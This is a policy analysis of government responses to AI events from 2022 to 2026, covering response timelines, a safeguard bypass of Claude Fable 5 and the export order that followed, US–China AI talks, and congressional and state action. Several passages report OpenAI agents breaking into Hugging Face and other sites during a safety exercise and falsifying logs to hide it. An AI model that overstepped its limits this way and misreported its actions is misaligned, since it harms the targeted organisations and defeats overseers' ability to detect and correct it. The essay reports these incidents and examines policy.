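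Share prices measure expected profits more directly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a paper from 2023, argued that if investors expected AGI, its suppliers would be very valuable and the companies it could replace would be cheap. The paper took the absence of this pattern as evidence that investors did not expect AGI. Suppliers have since become far more valuable, so that half of the argument is out of date. But investors are far from settled in their view. Those convinced that AGI was a few years away would have had little reason to sell AI shares, yet a sell-off in these shares took South Korea's main index down by 5.5 per cent on 13 October 2026, according to The Korea Times.

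## Whether belief has led to action

Bond investors react to a new AI model within days. Governments will usually be slower, because they have to find the legal power to respond and agree to use it. One can also time governments by counting the days from an event to the first official statement and the first measure. The figures in brackets below are days since the event became public, unless marked otherwise.

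| Event | Public from | First official statement | First measure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: release of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | President Biden says AI could be dangerous, 4 April 2023 (125 days) | Executive order with a duty to report, 30 October 2023 (334 days) | Yes, until January 2025 |
| China: release of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Draft rules, 11 April 2023 (132 days) | Rules on generative AI services in force, 15 August 2023 (258 days) | Yes |
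| China: spread of humanlike chatbots | No single date | Draft rules, 27 December 2025 | Rules in force, 15 July 2026 (200 days after the draft) | Yes |
| US and China: presidents agree to hold talks on AI | 19 May 2026 | Same day | Dialogue and incident channel, 25 September 2026 (129 days) | No |
| US: a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 12–13 June (within a day) | Export controls on two models, 12 June (same day) | Yes, until 30 June |
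| US: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | House members ask for a briefing (within weeks) | Senate inquiry, 5–11 September (51–57 days) | No |
| US: Dario Amodei asks for a slower pace | 12 September 2026 | By 14 September (2 days) | White House accord, 29 September (17 days) | No |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's technical report and Axios. The Associated Press reported the date of the accord, and the South China Morning Post reported when the chatbot rules began.

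Government statements and measures that followed the break-in Hugging Face announced on 16 July were not necessarily responses to it. On 30 September, Reuters reported that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but according to Axios the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Xi Jinping first spoke of losing control of AI on 17 July, three days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so he can't have been reacting to that discovery. China's regulator updated its AI safety framework in September 2026, but it had also published versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so the latest one may simply have been due.

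### Two incidents, two speeds

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon found that they could prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government heard about their report, it ordered Anthropic on Friday afternoon to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers on a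 particular frontier model.

Officials who fail to act only because nobody has told them of a danger should act once somebody does. In this case, they acted three days after the model's release.

Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Two leaders of a House subcommittee asked for a briefing, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September. But four months after the attack, campaigners were still hoping that Congress would make companies report such incidents. By contrast, a bypass that had apparently harmed nobody had led to a binding order within days.

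The available legal powers explain the difference better than ignorance does, since officials had far more information about the second incident. The Commerce Department already licensed exports of sensitive technology and could stretch that system to cover a model, but no agency had a comparable system for checking how a company contains its agents. The American cities that tested letters showed the same preference for existing routines. The danger also looked different, because export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and at Hugging Face an American company's software had attacked another company without any foreign involvement.

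A dispute between the government and Anthropic may also have contributed to the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). But the dispute is at most part of the explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

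Officials can also be told about an incident without understanding it. On 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). By then OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks on American targets. If he meant it literally, one of the best-briefed officials in the government had missed the main lesson of the summer, that a system can attack someone without anyone ordering it to.

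### When speed is a bad sign

The Fable order is the fastest response in the table, but it has the weakest published evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had already found that other public models could discover the same minor flaws without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

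A simple calculation shows why this matters. It makes sense to impose a restriction if

*p × H × s > C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger leads to harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of it that the restriction would prevent and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that attackers will use the bypass to do $50 billion of damage, and that suspending the model costs $200 million. If the suspension would prevent all the damage, its expected benefit is $500 million and it is clearly worthwhile. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, it might prevent only 2 per cent of the damage, and the benefit falls to $10 million. The danger is equally serious in both cases.

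The figures are invented, but they can also be used to defend the order. An official who thought the two cases equally likely would expect a benefit of about $255 million, enough to justify switching the model off while someone checked. The government partly lifted the restrictions after 14 days and removed them after 18, so it treated the order as reversible, as Collingridge would have advised.

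However, Anthropic needed only hours to check whether older models could do the same thing. The government's testing institute, then called CAISI, had the staff to run this check, and the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release. It is not known whether anyone asked CAISI before issuing the order. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in giving a favourable account, and the government has not published its own evidence.

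The remedy was also poorly suited to the stated danger, which was that hostile people might use Fable for cyberattacks. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one, but the original order left Americans' access alone. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Alignment, as researchers use the word, is a separate problem from restricting foreign access to a model.

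The episode brought the government better information. Anthropic promised earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and quick notice of serious bypasses. An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, and the export controls that followed ten days later gave them a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's promises are also voluntary, and it asked for a law that would hold every frontier developer to them.

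### Knowing the risk and wanting the lead

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. Revoking the order is better evidence of disagreement than failing to write a rule would have been, because the new administration chose to remove a binding measure that was already in place.

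The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was also selective. Trump and six companies signed it seventeen days after Amodei's essay. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei had asked for, but none of them would slow development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

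The timing does not prove that the accord was a response to Amodei, because in the four days before the signing the press had also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites and that the company had paused training and shelved a new model. If the administration had thought the danger was invented, it would have had little reason to sign anything about controls and auditors, except perhaps to quieten criticism shortly before an election. The accord's content is consistent with officials accepting that the companies need some supervision but being unwilling to give up speed to get it.

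Trump has said much the same about regulation. After the APEC summit in November he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. This is a coherent reason to reject a limit on the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty to report incidents, which would cost the companies little and leave them free to build what they like. If officials had weighed the risk and decided that keeping the lead in AI mattered more, they would probably oppose expensive safeguards and require the cheap ones, but they have made even the cheap ones voluntary.

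### Talks between rivals

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so it cannot have prompted the agreement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

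China and the US held talks on AI the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the talks were part of the regular trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment.

On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology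 "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). But at the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Neither text defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November the investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, was still asking whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche explained why a channel could be valuable, writing that if an American AI agent accidentally entered Chinese infrastructure,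 it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

Washington might not know about it either. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a Chinese ministry's website instead, a hotline would have been useless for up to 54 days, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the agent had done. A federal requirement to report such incidents would therefore improve the hotline more than better equipment would, and the United States could adopt one without China's consent.

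The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major operation should be launched without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In his remarks published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but didn't mention weapons.

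The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put the 2024 one in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major, what a person would have to do, or how anyone would check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved" under the understanding.

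Each government also has plans that a strict rule would hinder. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Liao. In September the American defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

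Distrust limits how far the talks can go, even if both presidents are sincere. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent had warned a week earlier against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as the relationship allowed.

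This supports the view that governments are unable to act, but only on measures that require the other side's cooperation. Neither country needs its rival to cooperate before inspecting its own laboratories, unless it thinks inspections would make it lose the race.

### Congress, the veto and the midterms

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as his partner in the House. The announcement cited the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed 49 days earlier. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and the bill would also direct the government to seek the same ban worldwide. Common Dreams reports that the pause would last until there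 were federal safety regulations and that the bill would create a new Cabinet-level agency for AI.

Sanders defines superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". If the ban applies only to systems that meet both conditions, regulators would learn that a system was illegal when it was already out of control. If greater intelligence is enough, they would need a test for it, which would be hard to design because AI can already surpass experts at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. The pause would avoid part of this problem by stopping development earlier, but it would be much more expensive and would need a definition of "advanced".

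The bill had almost no chance of passing in a Congress that Republicans controlled, and it lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. After the election Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, a pause and a moratorium on data centres. Whether the majority could pass them depends first on its size. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House.

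| Obstacle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 of 44 |
| Veto, in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 of 44 |
| Veto, in the House | 290 of 435 | 40 of 185 |

A filibuster is a delaying tactic that lets a minority of senators block most bills. Wiblin thinks supporters of an AI bill could probably overcome one, because several Republican senators already want to act. Overriding a veto would take about a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and more than a fifth of those in the House. Democrats are also unlikely to all support a measure as drastic as the Sanders bill.

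A veto is an obstacle for Congress, but the president who issues it is also part of the government. If Congress passes a bill in 2027 and Trump vetoes it, it would be misleading to say that "the government" understood the danger but was unable to act, because Congress would have wanted to act and the president would have refused.

Wiblin also describes four ways to make progress without overriding Trump on the main question. Congress could pass measures both parties like, put others into bills a president can hardly refuse to sign, question nominees for important posts, and hold hearings. He expects that some bipartisan measures, such as stronger protection against theft of AI models, could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, enough to override a veto there. The annual defence bill could carry proper funding for CAISSI, the testing institute. In hearings, committees could make company staff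 answer under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished.

These possibilities make the new Congress a useful test of whether inability explains inaction. The filibuster and the veto can explain why a ban on superintelligence fails, but not why a committee fails to question witnesses it has the power to summon. If the new majority holds few hearings and leaves CAISSI short of money, lack of interest would be a better explanation than lack of power.

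The election is weak evidence that voters want Congress to act on AI before other issues. Wiblin says AI was not among the top three issues and guesses it was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans. Lobbying discourages Congress from acting, and a member who votes for strict rules may face opposition from the industry's political fund at the next election.

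### What the states did instead

State governments have had more success, though they also needed several attempts. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law that relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced.

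The California case partly supports all three readings. Legislators understood the warning well enough to write a bill in response. The governor disagreed with their method and gave a reason. Industry pressure probably helped weaken the result, although nobody outside his office can say by how much. New York's law went through similar bargaining.

The federal government could undo some state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget-bill measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote shows that party discipline on AI can fail, since nearly every Republican voted against something the White House and much of the industry wanted. But many of them were defending state laws on child safety and musicians' rights, so the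 vote doesn't show that 99 senators support controlling superintelligence.

### Fast rules in China, and reasons to wait

China has the shortest interval in the table from an event to a binding rule that is still in force. Its cyberspace regulator published a draft 132 days after the release of ChatGPT, and the final rules took effect 126 days after the draft. The regulator could move quickly because it did not need a legislative vote and already supervised online content and recommendation algorithms. The rules make providers of public generative AI services responsible for what their systems produce, including political content, and require some providers to pass a security assessment.

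They exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. The rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, also cover services and address problems such as emotional dependence. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory during training would be largely outside both sets of rules, much as OpenAI's experimental agents were outside most American rules. The Chinese regulator's speed is therefore good evidence that the state takes AI's effect on public opinion and social order seriously, but weak evidence that it is ready for a loss of control over AI.

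A government may also have good reason to wait if better evidence is likely to arrive soon and a rule would be costly and hard to repeal. Acting now would mean giving up the chance to write a better rule later. Newsom's veto can be defended on these grounds, because the law he signed in 2025 drew on a year of expert work that had not been done when he rejected the first bill.

Waiting is a reasoned choice only if someone uses the time to learn. A government that planned to decide in a year would want strong testing bodies, prompt reports of incidents, and its own experts inside or close to the laboratories. The Trump administration has accepted early access to models and set up a dialogue with China. But it has left its testing institute without enough money or stable leadership, and made incident reports voluntary. These choices are hard to reconcile with a plan to wait for better information.

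### Which responses came in jumps

The Hugging Face attack fits the pattern of sudden attention followed by little legislation. Within two months there were letters, an inquiry and a bill to ban superintelligence, each of which a single committee or even a single senator can start. No statute followed, as one would expect if friction is greatest at the last stages of policymaking. Wiblin believes that the attack and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. ChatGPT drew a larger response, which led to binding measures in both countries within a year, though the American one lasted less than fifteen months.

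The Fable order was also abrupt, but it was prompted by a company's private report to officials who already had the legal power to act, not by a public event, so it was closer to Szilard's letter to Roosevelt than to an oil spill. The talks between Washington and Beijing followed the calendar of summits in May, September and November, with another meeting expected at the G20 in Miami in December. The state laws and the Chinese service rules came from ordinary legislative and regulatory work over months or years.

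Wiblin expects that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack will change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. He warns that most of the legislators involved would then know less about AI than those who work on it now, that the public would be angrier, and that interfering with AI companies might become popular in itself. He therefore wants supporters of regulation to draft good legislation in advance. Birkland's research on disasters gives this advice some support, because it found that prior organisation mattered, but the AI companies and their political fund are already organised too.
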